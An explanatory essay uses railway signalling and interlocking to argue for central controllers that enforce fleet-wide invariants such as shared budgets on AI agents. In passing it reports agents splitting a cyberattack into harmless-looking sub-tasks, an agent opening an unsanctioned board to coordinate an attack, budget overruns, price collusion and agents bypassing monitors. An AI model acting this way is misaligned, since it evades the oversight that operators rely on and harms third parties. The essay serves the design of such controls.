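# Fleet-level safety guarantees for AI agents under a central controller, and what railway signalling teaches about them

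## Railway signalling and the argument drawn from it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions by itself, either in software (sending a payment, editing a file) or in the physical world (driving a car). A fleet is many agents deployed together under one operator or one set of rules. Even if a developer tests every agent in a fleet alone and finds each one safe, those tests guarantee little about the fleet as a whole. For example, ten purchasing agents can each keep to a $1,000 limit and together spend $10,000 from a shared budget of $5,000.

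Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* calls it a "false assurance" to infer that a group of agents is safe because each agent is. It cites agents deemed safe that proved capable of cyberattacks once they divided the work into innocuous-looking sub-tasks. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) draws a similar lesson from an incident among OpenAI's agents in July 2026. One agent opened an unsanctioned message board, where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and the board was also used to coordinate a cyberattack. The safety of such a group depends partly on how its members interact and how behaviour spreads among them.

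Railways faced this kind of problem in the nineteenth century. A driver who handles a train perfectly can still hit another train, because the other train may be out of sight until it is too late to brake. Railways responded by taking the decision to proceed away from the driver. A train moves only with permission, and a controller called an interlocking withholds permission for any movement that would conflict with one already under way. An AI fleet could likewise have a central controller (control theory calls it a supervisor) that grants or refuses permission for the agents' actions. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes one, called a "governor", that enforces global budgets, conflict checks and stop conditions.

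### How operators supervise agents in 2026

Most central supervision of software agents is still closer to record-keeping than to signalling. Microsoft uses Agent 365 to track the hundreds of thousands of agents inside the company, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026). Its registry lists each agent's owner, the platform it came from, its intended users and whether it is still in service. Administrators use the registry to find ownerless or duplicate agents and to decide which ones need attention first, while a separate Microsoft product monitors running agents for threats. Microsoft (2026) reported that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 by November 2026.

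Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells something nearer to a controller. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the general release on 3 March of central rules that operators attach to a gateway between agents and the tools they call. The gateway intercepts each request and allows or refuses it. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that nobody can predict a language model's decisions in advance, so the operator should treat the model as untrusted and put the enforcement outside it. Once an operator attaches a set of rules, the gateway blocks every request that no rule permits. It covers only the tool traffic that passes through it. It also applies the rules to one request at a time. A rule can cap a refund at $500, but it keeps no running total of refunds across all the agents because the rule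 language leaves out stateful operations.

A Waymo robotaxi needs no permission from the centre for its ordinary driving, unlike a train at a red signal, which may not move until someone grants it permission. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026) reports that the company had 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and intended to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. In February, when the fleet had 3,000 cars, about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any moment, or one for every 43 cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the assistants do not watch the cars continuously but answer requests from a car's software, which can use or reject their advice. A report from US senator Edward Markey's office raises doubts about how reliably the software rejects bad advice. Every company the office surveyed claimed that its cars would ignore dangerous suggestions, but a federal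 investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on that claim.

### What a signalling system does

*Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) names two principles that all signalling systems share: trains must not collide, and they must not derail. At a junction, movable rails called points (switches, in America) send a train one way or the other, and if they move under a train, it may derail. The system therefore has to confirm that the points are locked before a train reaches them, and keep them locked until it has passed.

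To prevent collisions, engineers divide the line into sections and, as a rule, let only one train at a time into each. A signal at the entrance shows the driver whether the train may enter; a signal "at danger" means stop. A route is a path from one signal to another, through particular sections and over particular points. The interlocking sits between the person or computer requesting a route and the equipment on the ground. It lets a signal show "proceed" only when the route is safe to use, which requires, among other things, that the points are in the correct position and that no conflicting route is in use.

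All of this depends on detecting where the trains are, which the first railways could not do. According to Rail Engineer's *Railway 200*, most British lines from the mid-1830s relied on a man beside the track, known as a policeman, who showed a danger signal if a second train arrived close behind the first. After a fixed interval, typically five minutes, he showed caution instead, and later clear. He did not know whether the first train had left the section. If it had broken down round the bend, the second train ran into it. In 1842 William Fothergill Cooke proposed using the electric telegraph to keep trains apart by distance instead of time. Thirty years later the American engineer William Robinson invented the track circuit, which detects trains directly. A current runs through the two rails of a section, and a train's wheels and axles change the circuit by connecting the rails. British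 railways at first fitted track circuits mainly at high-risk places, then more widely after accidents at Hawes Junction in 1910 and at Quintinshill in 1915, where 226 people died. Signallers' errors caused both accidents.

With lineside signals, a driver can still misjudge the braking and pass a red one. Modern systems reduce this risk by sending the permission to the train itself. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the European Train Control System does this. A control centre uses the trains' positions to work out how far each may safely go, then sends it a movement authority by radio. For both trains and AI agents, an authority is a limited permission to act; a train's movement authority lets it run as far as a stated place. Equipment on board turns the authority into a braking curve, the highest speed at each point on the line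 from which the train can still stop in time. In the simplest case, with steady braking at *b* metres per second squared and *d* metres left to run, that speed is √(2*bd*) metres per second. A train that brakes at 0.5 m/s² can travel at about 114 km/h with a kilometre left and about 57 km/h with 250 metres left. (Real systems add margins for gradients, for the delay before the brakes take effect and for errors in the train's estimate of its own position.) If the train goes faster than the curve allows, the equipment applies the brakes whatever the driver does, which engineers call automatic train protection.

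Deciding which train should go first is a separate job called traffic management, and this separation may be the most important thing about railway signalling for the argument about AI. Traffic management schedules trains for punctuality, short waits and fair treatment of competing operators, while the interlocking deals only with safety. In British control centres from the late 1980s, for instance, a computer working from the timetable could request routes automatically, and the interlocking granted or refused them just as it would for a human signaller. Bad scheduling software could still make every train late, but the interlocking would refuse any request for a route that conflicted with one already set.

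Scheduling can therefore be quite flexible. *Effects of Social Interactions in Self-Organising Railway Traffic Management* (2026) proposes that trains negotiate their order among themselves, and that a central step then merges their choices and removes any remaining conflicts. AWS separates planning from enforcement in much the same way in software, by putting enforcement outside the language model. The agents can plan in any way, provided that something simpler checks each action before it takes effect.

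### From levers to computers

Charles Gregory built a rudimentary interlocking at Bricklayers Arms Junction, in London, in 1843. *On the Fixed Signals of Railways*, a paper of 1874, describes how it worked. Chains from all the signals ended in stirrups on a single frame. When the switchman pressed one stirrup down with his foot, it moved a linkage that blocked the stirrups of the conflicting signals. He worked the points by hand from the same platform, but their levers were not connected to the stirrups, so he could still clear a signal while the points were set the wrong way.

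Engineers first tried coupling each set of points to its signal so that the two would move together, but sometimes only one moved. They solved the problem by imposing an order on the movements. At East Retford, in 1852, a flat bar with a hole in it travelled with the points, and the rod that worked the signal could drop through the hole only if the points lay correctly. Once through, the rod locked the bar and the points in place. The 1874 paper generalises this into a definition that is still useful: a signal cannot begin to clear until the points have finished moving, and the points cannot begin to move until every signal concerned is fully at danger.

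For decades afterwards, sliding metal bars under the signal box floor carried out the logic of a junction. This mechanical locking lasted well (an 1875 frame near Warrington is still in use) but scaled badly. London Bridge signal box, built in 1928, had 311 levers, and the length of its mechanical locking caused a lot of trouble, according to the local-history site Greenwich Industrial History (2020). The North Kent box of 1929 was the first to do all its interlocking electrically, which was also much cheaper to install and alter.

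Ter Beek and colleagues date relay interlockings from that year. A relay is an electrically operated switch. The designer of a relay interlocking can wire one contact for each condition into the circuit that clears a signal, so that current reaches the signal only when all the conditions hold. Computer-based interlockings followed from 1978. British Rail and two signalling suppliers developed one of the earliest, the Solid State Interlocking, in the 1980s, and it remains the predominant computer-based type on Britain's main lines. The rule from East Retford stayed in place through all these changes.

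### Right-side and wrong-side failures

All railway equipment eventually fails, so signalling engineers care a great deal about whether it fails safely. They call a fault that leaves the system safe, though perhaps stopped, a right-side failure, and one that leaves it dangerous a wrong-side failure. Early signal builders weighted the mechanism so that the arm would return to danger, the stop position, if something snapped. A broken wire then caused only a delay. Track circuits follow the same principle. Current in the rails holds a relay in the position that means "no train here", so a dead battery has the same effect as a train, and the signals stay at danger.

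The 1876 accident at Abbots Ripton is an example of the other kind. Signals at that time normally stood at clear and went to danger only when there was something to protect. On the type used there, the arm dropped into a slot in the post when the line was clear. During a snowstorm, snow and ice held the arm in the slot, so the signal still showed clear, and a serious accident followed. The railways then stopped using slotted posts and stopped leaving signals at clear. A signal now stays at danger until the interlocking's conditions for clearing it are met, and AWS chose the same default for its gateway.

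No design makes wrong-side failures impossible, so standards limit their rate. European railway standards grade safety functions by Safety Integrity Level, from 1 to 4, and engineers commonly build interlockings and train protection to level 4. A function at that level may fail dangerously at a rate of between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ per hour. The upper limit is equivalent to one failure in 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years. That limit applies to each function separately, so a network with a thousand of them, all running continuously at the upper limit, would have a dangerous failure about every eleven years on average. Right-side failures do not count towards the limit and may be far more common. Nobody can demonstrate such a low rate by ordinary testing, so the standards also govern how engineers write the software, including, since 2001, the use of mathematical proof.

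### The argument in six premises

With AI agents in place of trains, the reasoning behind an interlocking becomes an argument with six premises.

1. The hazard can be written as a global invariant over state that the controller tracks. A global invariant is a condition on the combined state of the whole fleet that must hold at every moment. For trains it might be that no two occupy the same section; for the purchasing agents, that money spent plus money committed never exceeds $5,000.

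2. Every relevant action needs the controller's permission. This property is complete mediation: no relevant action can happen without passing the controller's check. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), a design for checking the actions of mixed fleets of AI agents, adopts it as a goal for every action that runs through its own instruments, and excludes from its guarantee any action that bypasses them.

3. The controller's rules preserve the invariant. The condition holds at the start, and every step that the rules allow leads from a state in which it holds to another in which it holds. A condition with both properties is an inductive invariant, and it is what Iliasov and colleagues try to prove, by computer, about the data in British interlockings.

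4. The controller's picture of the fleet is true and timely, and the controller can prevent what it must. Track circuits supply the picture on a railway, and locks on the points and automatic brakes supply the means of prevention. A fleet of software agents would need a current record of what each agent has done, and some way to make a refusal stick.

5. There is a safe state to fall back on, meaning a condition that the fleet can enter and remain in without causing harm. For trains this is usually to stand still with the signals at danger.

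6. The controller does not itself fail dangerously. Its faults are right-side failures, apart from a remainder rare enough to accept, as with the rate for Safety Integrity Level 4.

Conclusion: the fleet keeps the invariant.

The core of the argument is a mathematical induction. If the condition is true at the start, nothing relevant happens without permission, and no permitted action can make the condition false, then it remains true after any number of actions. This establishes the condition only in the controller's record. It also holds for the fleet if the record is accurate and refusals actually stop things from happening. The safe state matters because the controller must be able to keep refusing. If standing still were as dangerous as moving, there would be times when neither permitting nor refusing a move would be safe. The whole argument concerns the rules as the engineers wrote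 them, so the machine must either run them faithfully or stop.

The conclusion is narrower than "the fleet is safe", because purchasing agents that stay within their budget may still buy the wrong things. But none of the six premises concerns the agents' goals, training or intelligence. Similarly, in a Victorian lever frame, a bar with a hole in it determined whether a lever could move, whatever the signaller intended.

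## Global invariants and why no single agent can keep them

Premise 1 holds only if engineers can write the hazard as a global invariant. The fleet's state at one instant consists of what each agent has done, what it is holding, and whatever the agents share, such as an account balance or a code repository. A run is a sequence of these states, *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂, …, in which each action leads from one state to the next. A condition *I* is an invariant if *I*(*s*) is true for every state *s* in every run that can occur. It is global if one agent's part of the state is not enough to determine whether it is true.

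*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) separates local rules from cross-cutting ones by their state footprint, the parts of the state that a rule refers to. If the footprint lies entirely within the state one agent works with, the rule is local, and that agent can keep it alone. If it overlaps with the footprints of two or more agents, the rule is cross-cutting. "No purchase above $1,000" is local to the agent making the purchase. "Total spending never exceeds $5,000" and "no two agents change this file at once" are cross-cutting.

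### Safety, liveness and rates

Invariants are a kind of safety property. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished safety properties from liveness properties. A safety property holds if something never happens, and a liveness property holds if something eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact by treating a property as the set of runs that satisfy it. Every run that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can repair the violation. For a liveness property, any finite beginning of a run can still be continued in a way that satisfies the property.

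A spending limit is a safety property because it must hold at every moment. If a fleet with a $100,000 limit spends $105,000, a later refund may restore the balance but doesn't undo the violation. "Every approved purchase eventually goes through" is a liveness property, because a purchase that has waited a month may still go through tomorrow. Adding a 24-hour deadline turns it into a safety property, because completing a purchase late doesn't undo the missed deadline.

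Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A global invariant covers only the safety part. A controller that refused every request would keep the fleet within budget, but the fleet would buy nothing. A controller that can only block actions also cannot ensure that agents take useful ones.

Some safety properties depend on past events. One of Alpern and Schneider's examples is first come, first served, and a snapshot of who is being served now does not show whether anyone jumped the queue. The controller can still treat this as an invariant if it records the order of arrival. Many rules for fleets, such as "at most 20 writes an hour", need a similar record.

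Developers often measure an agent's reliability in a different way, as a rate. Suppose tests show that an agent breaks some rule once in a million actions. If a fleet of such agents takes ten million actions a day, the expected number of violations is

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10 a day,

or one every 2.4 hours, which is far more often than Safety Integrity Level 4 allows a railway function to fail dangerously. If the violations are independent of one another, the chance of a day with none is about *e*⁻¹⁰, or one in 22,000.

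To bring the expected number of violations down to one a year, the developer would have to cut the rate to one in 3.65 billion actions. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, it would have to test about 11 billion actions without a violation, which is three years of the fleet's entire traffic. The violations are also unlikely to be independent. Agents that run on the same model may all make the same mistake on the same day, so a month without violations is weak evidence that the fleet is safe.

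This arithmetic applies only to rules that an individual agent can break. A fleet can break a global invariant even when every agent's own violation rate is zero.

### Two permitted purchases, one overspent budget

In Sterling's example, two agents share a budget of $100,000. Agent A can spend $45,000 or nothing, agent B can spend $60,000 or nothing, and each sees only its own state. If both spend, the fleet exceeds its budget by $5,000, even though each agent made a purchase it was allowed to make.

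More capable agents would have the same problem, because A cannot see B's state. A has to act the same way whether B has already spent its $60,000 or has spent nothing. If A buys, the fleet overspends in the first case, and if A holds back, it gives up a purchase the fleet could afford in the second.

Showing both agents the shared balance helps, but it leaves a gap between checking the balance and spending. Both agents can read "$100,000 left" at the same moment, confirm that their own purchase fits, and buy. Database engineers call this pattern write skew, and *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) defined it. Two transactions read the same data, each checks that its own change is allowed, and then they change different items. In the paper's example, a bank lets one of a couple's accounts go negative as long as the sum of their accounts does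 not. With $50 in each of two accounts, two simultaneous withdrawals of $90, one from each account, both pass the check and leave the couple at minus $80.

*Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (2012) gives an example in which two doctors, Alice and Bob, are the only ones on call. At the same time, each confirms that two doctors are on call and then goes off call, which leaves nobody. If the two requests had run one after the other, in either order, the second would have failed the check. Locking the record that each request changes does not prevent this, because each request changes only that doctor's own record.

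Write skew is still possible in new commercial databases. *Aurora DSQL* (2026) explains that the designers of that cloud database chose an isolation level that permits it, mainly so that fewer transactions abort. The paper acknowledges that this limits which business constraints transactions can enforce. Customers work around this by arranging their data so that conflicting changes touch the same record. For instance, if every purchase has to update a single running total, the database detects the conflict between two concurrent purchases and aborts one.

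AI agents make the gap between looking and acting much longer. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe two coding agents working on one program. Agent A reads a file and starts writing code that calls one of its functions. While A is still working, agent B renames the function. Each agent completes its own task correctly, but the program no longer runs. Tool calls take milliseconds, but a model may reason for seconds or minutes, and anything it read at the start can go out of date while it does. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) gives a coding example that is write skew in the strict sense. A refactoring agent finds no references to a definition and deletes it, while a debugging agent sees the definition and adds a reference to it.

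*CoAgent* (2026) cites an audit of more than 200 records of multi-agent work that attributed over a third of all failures to misalignment between agents, including cases where agents acted on the same resource unaware of each other. In a small experiment in *S-Bus* (2026), four agents wrote to one shared entry at the same time and silently overwrote each other's work in all 20 trials.

The best source on budgets is *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), which collects 63 confirmed cases of AI agents overrunning them. Its wider catalogue contains 11 incidents of a race in which an agent delegates work to several others that draw on the same budget at once. When Khan reproduced the race, the unprotected version overspent in all 30 runs, while a version with a properly locked counter overspent in none of 30. The catalogue can't show how common overruns are because it is drawn from public reports of them,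 but the experiment suggests that overspending is very likely once the timing is wrong.

### When agents have to coordinate

Making agents wait for each other takes time, so it is useful to know which invariants require it. *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2014) describes a test called invariant confluence. Two parts of a system each start with a copy of the same state, in which the invariant holds. They work separately, each checking the invariant against its own copy, and end in valid states *D*₁ and *D*₂. The operations pass the test if merging the copies gives a valid state, written *D*₁ ⊔ *D*₂, for every pair of states that can arise in this way.

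Bailis and colleagues proved that if the operations pass the test, a system can keep the invariant, always give an answer and eventually bring its copies into agreement, without ever making one operation wait for another. They also proved that no system can do all of this if the operations fail the test.

Sterling's budget fails the test. Both copies start with nothing spent. A spends $45,000 in one and B spends $60,000 in the other. Each copy is valid, but the merged total of $105,000 exceeds the budget. A rule that all invoice numbers in the fleet must be unique passes if each agent takes numbers from its own range, because two agents can then never issue the same number. Agents can keep this global invariant without communicating, but only because somebody gave them separate ranges beforehand.

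The result depends on the operation as well as on the rule. The table applies some of Bailis and colleagues' results to fleets.

| Condition on the whole fleet | What the agents do | Must they coordinate? |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending stays under a limit | Spend | Yes |
| Total spending stays under a limit | Record refunds | No |
| Every invoice number is unique | Take any number from their own range | No |
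| Every invoice number is unique | Ask for a particular number | Yes |
| Every reference in the code has a definition | Add references | No |
| Every reference in the code has a definition | Delete definitions while others add references | Yes |
| At least one doctor is on call | Go off call | Yes |

Coordination also limits speed. If operations on a shared item must run one at a time and each takes *d* seconds, the system can complete at most 1/*d* of them per second. Bailis and colleagues calculated from network measurements that two servers that must agree on each operation can complete at most roughly 670 to 1,100 a second if they are in the same data centre, and about 12 a second if they are in Virginia and Oregon. A fleet that takes ten million actions a day averages about 116 a second. On those figures, a controller at one site could check every action against one shared total, but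 two sites on opposite coasts could not jointly approve each action.

This works only if *d* covers the check alone. If an agent locked the budget and then spent 30 seconds deciding what to buy, the whole fleet could make only two purchases a minute. Sterling's solution is much better. The agents decide what to buy first, and then a component that sees the total approves or rejects the finished proposal.

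### Splitting the limit into allowances

Another approach is to divide the limit in advance, which database researchers call escrow. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a counter that stands at 40 and must not fall below 10, which leaves 30 units. If three copies of the database receive ten units each, every copy can use its share without contacting the others, and together they can never use more than 30.

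Escrow replaces a global invariant with several local ones. If agents A and B each spend no more than their allowance, and the allowances add up to no more than $100,000, then total spending cannot exceed $100,000.

Splitting the budget between agents blocks purchases the fleet could afford. With $50,000 each, A can make its $45,000 purchase, but B cannot make its $60,000 purchase even if the whole $100,000 is unspent. If A gets $40,000 and B gets $60,000, B can buy but A cannot. No split leaves both agents free to buy, because their allowances would have to total $105,000. The problem grows with the number of agents. The ten purchasing agents that share $5,000 would get $500 each, half their individual limit.

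B could ask A for a spare $10,000, which Balegas and colleagues' system allows, but B would then have to wait for an answer, possibly for a long time if the connection is down. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, show that agents can spend while cut off from each other only if somebody has divided the money among them beforehand, with no overlap. Their reasoning resembles the argument about A and B above, since an agent that is cut off cannot tell whether another has already spent a shared dollar.

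Zhu and Wang also show how a lost message can make careful accounting fail. An operator authorises two payments and allots one each to workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its request, but the reply never arrives, so the controller assumes that A has died and returns A's payment to the common pool as unused. B then uses that payment as well. When A's original payment goes through, the fleet has made three payments when only two were authorised. To prevent this, Zhu and Wang keep every payment with an unknown outcome charged to the budget until reliable evidence settles what happened. If no evidence ever comes, the money is never released. They accept that loss because a timeout doesn't show whether the payment was made, so a refund based on one would be a guess.

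Allowances also require knowing each action's maximum price in advance, which AI services do not always provide. Khan's default estimate for a language model call reserves four to six times the actual cost. Khan's guarantee does not apply to models that reason at length before answering, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the output limit does not cap.

### Which hazards can be written this way

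Budgets suit premise 1 because they are numbers that change only when an agent spends. Other hazards vary a good deal.

Double booking is about as easy. The invariant is that no room has more than one booking for the same night, and the relevant state is a table of bookings. Agents have to coordinate when they want a particular room, because two of them can each put a different guest in room 12 for the same night without either one's copy of the table showing a conflict. An agent that needs any free room could work from its own block of rooms but, as usual with escrow, it may turn a guest away while another agent's block is half empty. One of Sterling's systems, which manages the disclosure of software vulnerabilities, enforces a rule of the same form, that no two vulnerabilities share an identifier.

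A cap on total writes to a service is a budget counted in writes. Zhu and Wang mention an incident-response agent that may make at most 20 writes to a live system. Sterling's disclosure system limits how many reports reach the same software maintainer within a sliding window, so the controller has to store when each report went out. Once it does, the rule is an ordinary condition on the present state. A cap on writes protects the service only from volume, because a write that deletes a database counts the same as one that corrects a typing error.

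Private data is harder to protect. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* that protected information can leak even when every model respects its own access limits, because the models' combined outputs may reconstruct it. Suppose three hospital agents answer questions about an unnamed patient. One gives the patient's age, another the ward and the third the date of admission. Each answer is harmless by itself, but together they may identify the patient.

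The operator can write a partial rule for this. The controller would log which facts about each patient have gone to which recipient, and block any answer that completes a combination on a forbidden list. But the hospital wants no recipient to be able to work out who the patient is. That depends on what the recipient already knows, which the controller has no record of, and on whether two accounts belong to the same person, which it may easily get wrong.

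Tacit price collusion, in which competing sellers' pricing agents settle on high prices without agreeing to, fits worst of all. Bisconti and colleagues cite market simulations in which independently aligned agents coordinated on prices above the competitive level. Each price may be lawful on its own. The harm is the difference between the actual prices and those that competition would have produced, and a controller can record only the actual ones. A cap on profit margins would be enforceable, but it could block sellers from raising prices because of a real shortage, and others could still collude below it. The agents would also normally belong to rival firms with no common controller, and if the firms set one up to decide what each of them may charge, it would look very much like a cartel.

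So premise 1 holds for sums, counts, exclusive use, uniqueness and references between records, as long as the agents change them only through actions that the controller records. For other hazards, the operator has to enforce a substitute rule that is strong enough to prevent the hazard. The railways' rule of one train to a section is such a substitute. It is stricter than necessary, since two trains can stand in one section without touching, but trains that obey it everywhere do not hit each other. A list of forbidden data combinations is a weaker substitute, because a fleet that obeys it can still reveal a patient's identity through a combination that nobody listed.

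No proof about the controller can close that gap. Bailis and colleagues warn that their analysis protects only the invariants it is given, and Sterling's guarantee likewise doesn't cover badly specified invariants, because the system will enforce them anyway. In the hospital, a perfect controller would guarantee that the agents never complete a listed combination, but whether that protects the patients would depend on which combinations are listed.

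## How an interlocking grants permission

Premise 2 of the argument is that every relevant action needs the controller's permission. Railways satisfy this premise with a fixed procedure called route setting, which is easiest to follow at a small station. *Encapsulating Formal Methods within Domain Specific Languages* (James and Roggenbach, 2014) uses one where all trains run in the same direction. Trains arrive on a single entry track, and the entry points send them to platform 1 or platform 2. After the platforms, the exit points join the two lines into a single exit track.

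The interlocking works from a table that signalling engineers draw up for each layout. For this station it has four rows. ("Normal" and "reverse" are the two positions of a set of points.)

| Route | Sections that must be empty | Points | When the points become free again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to platform 1 | Entry track, entry points, platform 1 | Entry points reverse | When the train has cleared them |
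| Entry to platform 2 | Entry track, entry points, platform 2 | Entry points normal | When the train has cleared them |
| Platform 1 to exit | Exit points, exit track | Exit points reverse | When the exit track is clear |
| Platform 2 to exit | Exit points, exit track | Exit points normal | When the exit track is clear |

The first two routes conflict because they share the entry track and need the entry points in opposite positions.

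Real tables have more columns. *Formal modelling and verification of interlocking systems featuring sequential release* (Vu, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2017) describes the tables for Denmark's new interlockings, in which each row also lists the conflicting routes, the signals that must stay at danger to keep other trains away, and any sections to keep free beyond the end of the route in case a train overshoots. *Verification of railway interlocking* (2016) describes an extra lock for each platform where trains run in both directions, so that a route into it from one end blocks every route into it from the other.

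### Setting a route step by step

Suppose that train A is approaching and needs platform 1. Under Vu and colleagues' procedure, this happens:

1. A signaller, or a traffic management computer, requests the route. Nothing on the ground moves yet.
2. The interlocking checks the request against the table. The entry track, the entry points and platform 1 must all be empty, and no conflicting route may be in use or in preparation.
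3. If the request passes, the interlocking reserves those sections for the route, commands the entry points to move to reverse and holds the protecting signals at danger.
4. It waits for equipment at the trackside to confirm that the points have moved. Vu and colleagues record the commanded position and the actual position separately, and the actual one has a third value for points that are still moving. The interlocking locks the route only when the two agree.
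5. The signal clears, and A may enter.
6. When a track circuit detects A on the route, the signal returns to danger so that no other train can follow.
7. As A leaves each section, the interlocking releases that section for other routes.

The last step, called sequential release, makes the entry points available as soon as A has cleared them, even if A is still rolling into the platform. A simpler interlocking would hold the whole route until A had finished with it.

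Now suppose that train B needs platform 2. The answer depends on when the signaller requests its route.

| Where train A is | Entry points | Request for platform 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching, with its route set | Locked in reverse | Refused, because the points are locked |
| On the entry track | Locked in reverse | Refused, because the points are locked and the entry track is occupied |
| On the entry points | Locked in reverse | Refused, because the points are locked and occupied |
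| At platform 1 | Free | Granted |

In the first row, every section is still empty. A controller that checked only the trains' positions would grant B's request and move the points in front of A. The interlocking refuses B's request because it has already reserved the points for A. The purchasing agents' invariant counts committed money for the same reason.

Once B gets its route, it can even overtake A. In James and Roggenbach's example, A waits at platform 1 while B runs through platform 2 and leaves the station. A then follows.

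*Verification of railway interlocking systems* (Busard, Cappart and colleagues, 2015) reproduces one of these rules from the data for Namêche, a Belgian station with 14 routes. The rule has ten conditions: the route must not already be set, six sets of points must be free to take the required position, and three locks must be off. If all ten hold, the interlocking marks the route as set, commands the six sets of points and turns on the three locks. Applying the rule requires no judgement or prediction of what any driver will do. The paper's model also handles one route request at a time, so two conflicting requests cannot both pass a check against the same empty junction. If they could, the result would be the railway version of write skew.

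### Why the default is refusal

In Vu and colleagues' model, every signal starts at danger and every route starts unset. The table lists the conditions for granting each route, and the interlocking refuses everything else. If an engineer forgets to list a route, trains can't use it, which is inconvenient but soon noticed. If the interlocking permitted routes by default, engineers would have to list every dangerous combination, and a forgotten one might go unnoticed until two trains collided.

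The same default applies when information is missing. If the trackside equipment does not confirm that the points have reached the required position, the interlocking treats them as out of position and the signal stays at danger.

Refusal by default does not help when a route is in the table but one of its conditions is missing. If the engineers forgot that the two platform routes conflict, the interlocking might grant both. Vu and colleagues' software compares each table with the track layout and reports such omissions. Engineers can go further and prove that a table is safe.

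Taking back a permission is harder than refusing it. If a signaller cancelled train A's route with A 100 metres from the signal, A might not be able to stop, and the points could move under it. *Experience using Coloured Petri Nets to Model Railway Interlocking Tables* (2014) describes the usual safeguard, called approach locking. Once the signal has cleared and a train is on the track leading up to it, the signaller can no longer cancel the route by the normal procedure.

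### Why an authority ends at a stated place

In the European Train Control System, the End of Authority is the far end of a movement authority, and ETF's *ERTMS Appendix 2 Glossary EN* (2019) gives the train's target speed there as zero. The authority ends there because the interlocking has checked and reserved the line only that far. The train must stop there even if the radio link fails, because it needs no further message to do so.

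Limited authorities also simplify the safety argument. Let *A*ᵢ be the set of sections in train *i*'s authority and *P*ᵢ the set of sections the train occupies. If every train stays within its authority (*P*ᵢ ⊆ *A*ᵢ) and no two authorities overlap (*A*ᵢ ∩ *A*ⱼ = ∅), then no two trains occupy the same section (*P*ᵢ ∩ *P*ⱼ = ∅). James and Roggenbach therefore set out to verify only that authorities never overlap, and assume the trains are well behaved.

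The controller keeps the trains' movement authorities from overlapping, which requires a view of the whole junction, while each train can stay within its own authority without knowing anything about the others. Unlike escrow, which divides a limit in advance, an interlocking allocates sections of track on request and takes them back as the train passes.

### Who makes the train obey

The interlocking directly controls the points but not the train. With lineside signals alone, stopping at a red signal depends on the driver. British trains passed signals at danger 306 times in 2024/25, 6% more than the year before, according to *ORR, RAIB, RSSB Annual Health and Safety Reports 2024/25*, a summary of industry figures by the rail union RMT.

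Automatic train protection brakes the train if the driver fails to. To brake in time, the onboard computer has to predict how the train will slow down. *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2022), from the EU's railway agency (ERA), explains that the computer does this using a mathematical model of the brakes and the track ahead. So automatic braking still depends on an estimate, though no longer on the driver's attention.

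### Complete mediation

Complete mediation requires every action that could make the invariant false to pass the controller's check. At a junction, these actions are moving the points and moving a train into a section.

Drivers cannot move the points from the cab. If they could, B's driver might switch them while A was passing over, and the table would give no protection. Mediation of train movements is weaker, because a driver can physically take a train past a red signal. It depends on the driver obeying the signal and on the automatic brakes.

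The guarantee depends on this property, because the induction in the first section covers only permitted steps. A single step that skips the check can cause a collision. Suppose A is standing on the entry points and the interlocking has refused B's route. If B passes the signal anyway, it may run into A, even though the interlocking worked correctly.

An operator of software agents can copy the arrangement at the points by letting the agents act only through the controller. The location of the check matters a lot. *Kairos* (2026) notes that a monitor placed where agents call their tools detects only the actions they declare. Its own monitor sits between an isolated agent and everything outside, and checks traffic in both directions on every channel. Agents that get around such a check are a serious problem in open environments, but if the isolation holds, an agent is like a train driver who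 can't reach the points.

### The same procedure for software agents

Sterling's design, Agentic Redux, is the closest counterpart to an interlocking among these systems. Each agent sees only the part of the overall state it needs for its job, and cannot change even that part directly. It can only propose an action to a central component called the meta-agent, which sees the whole state. The meta-agent works out what the state would become if it accepted the proposal, and checks that new state against each declared invariant in turn. If an invariant fails, the meta-agent stops checking and either rejects the proposal or refers it to a person, depending on the invariant. If every invariant holds, it commits the new state. In all three cases it adds one entry to a permanent log.

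The meta-agent uses ordinary code to check each proposal against a list of invariants. It handles proposals one at a time, which rules out write skew.

One of Sterling's applications works out whether Arizona's public health insurance will pay for a drug test. A patient who has been clean for more than 90 days may have three detailed tests in 90 days, but one with a recent positive result may have only one every seven days. David is in the first group, and his detailed test on 23 March is negative. On 26 March a quick test detects opioids, and the clinic orders another detailed test to confirm the result. The billing agent uses the claims history, which shows this as only the second of the three tests allowed. But the quick test has moved David into the stricter group, where a second detailed test within a week isn't covered. The meta-agent has both the claims and his new status, so it can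 decide coverage correctly.

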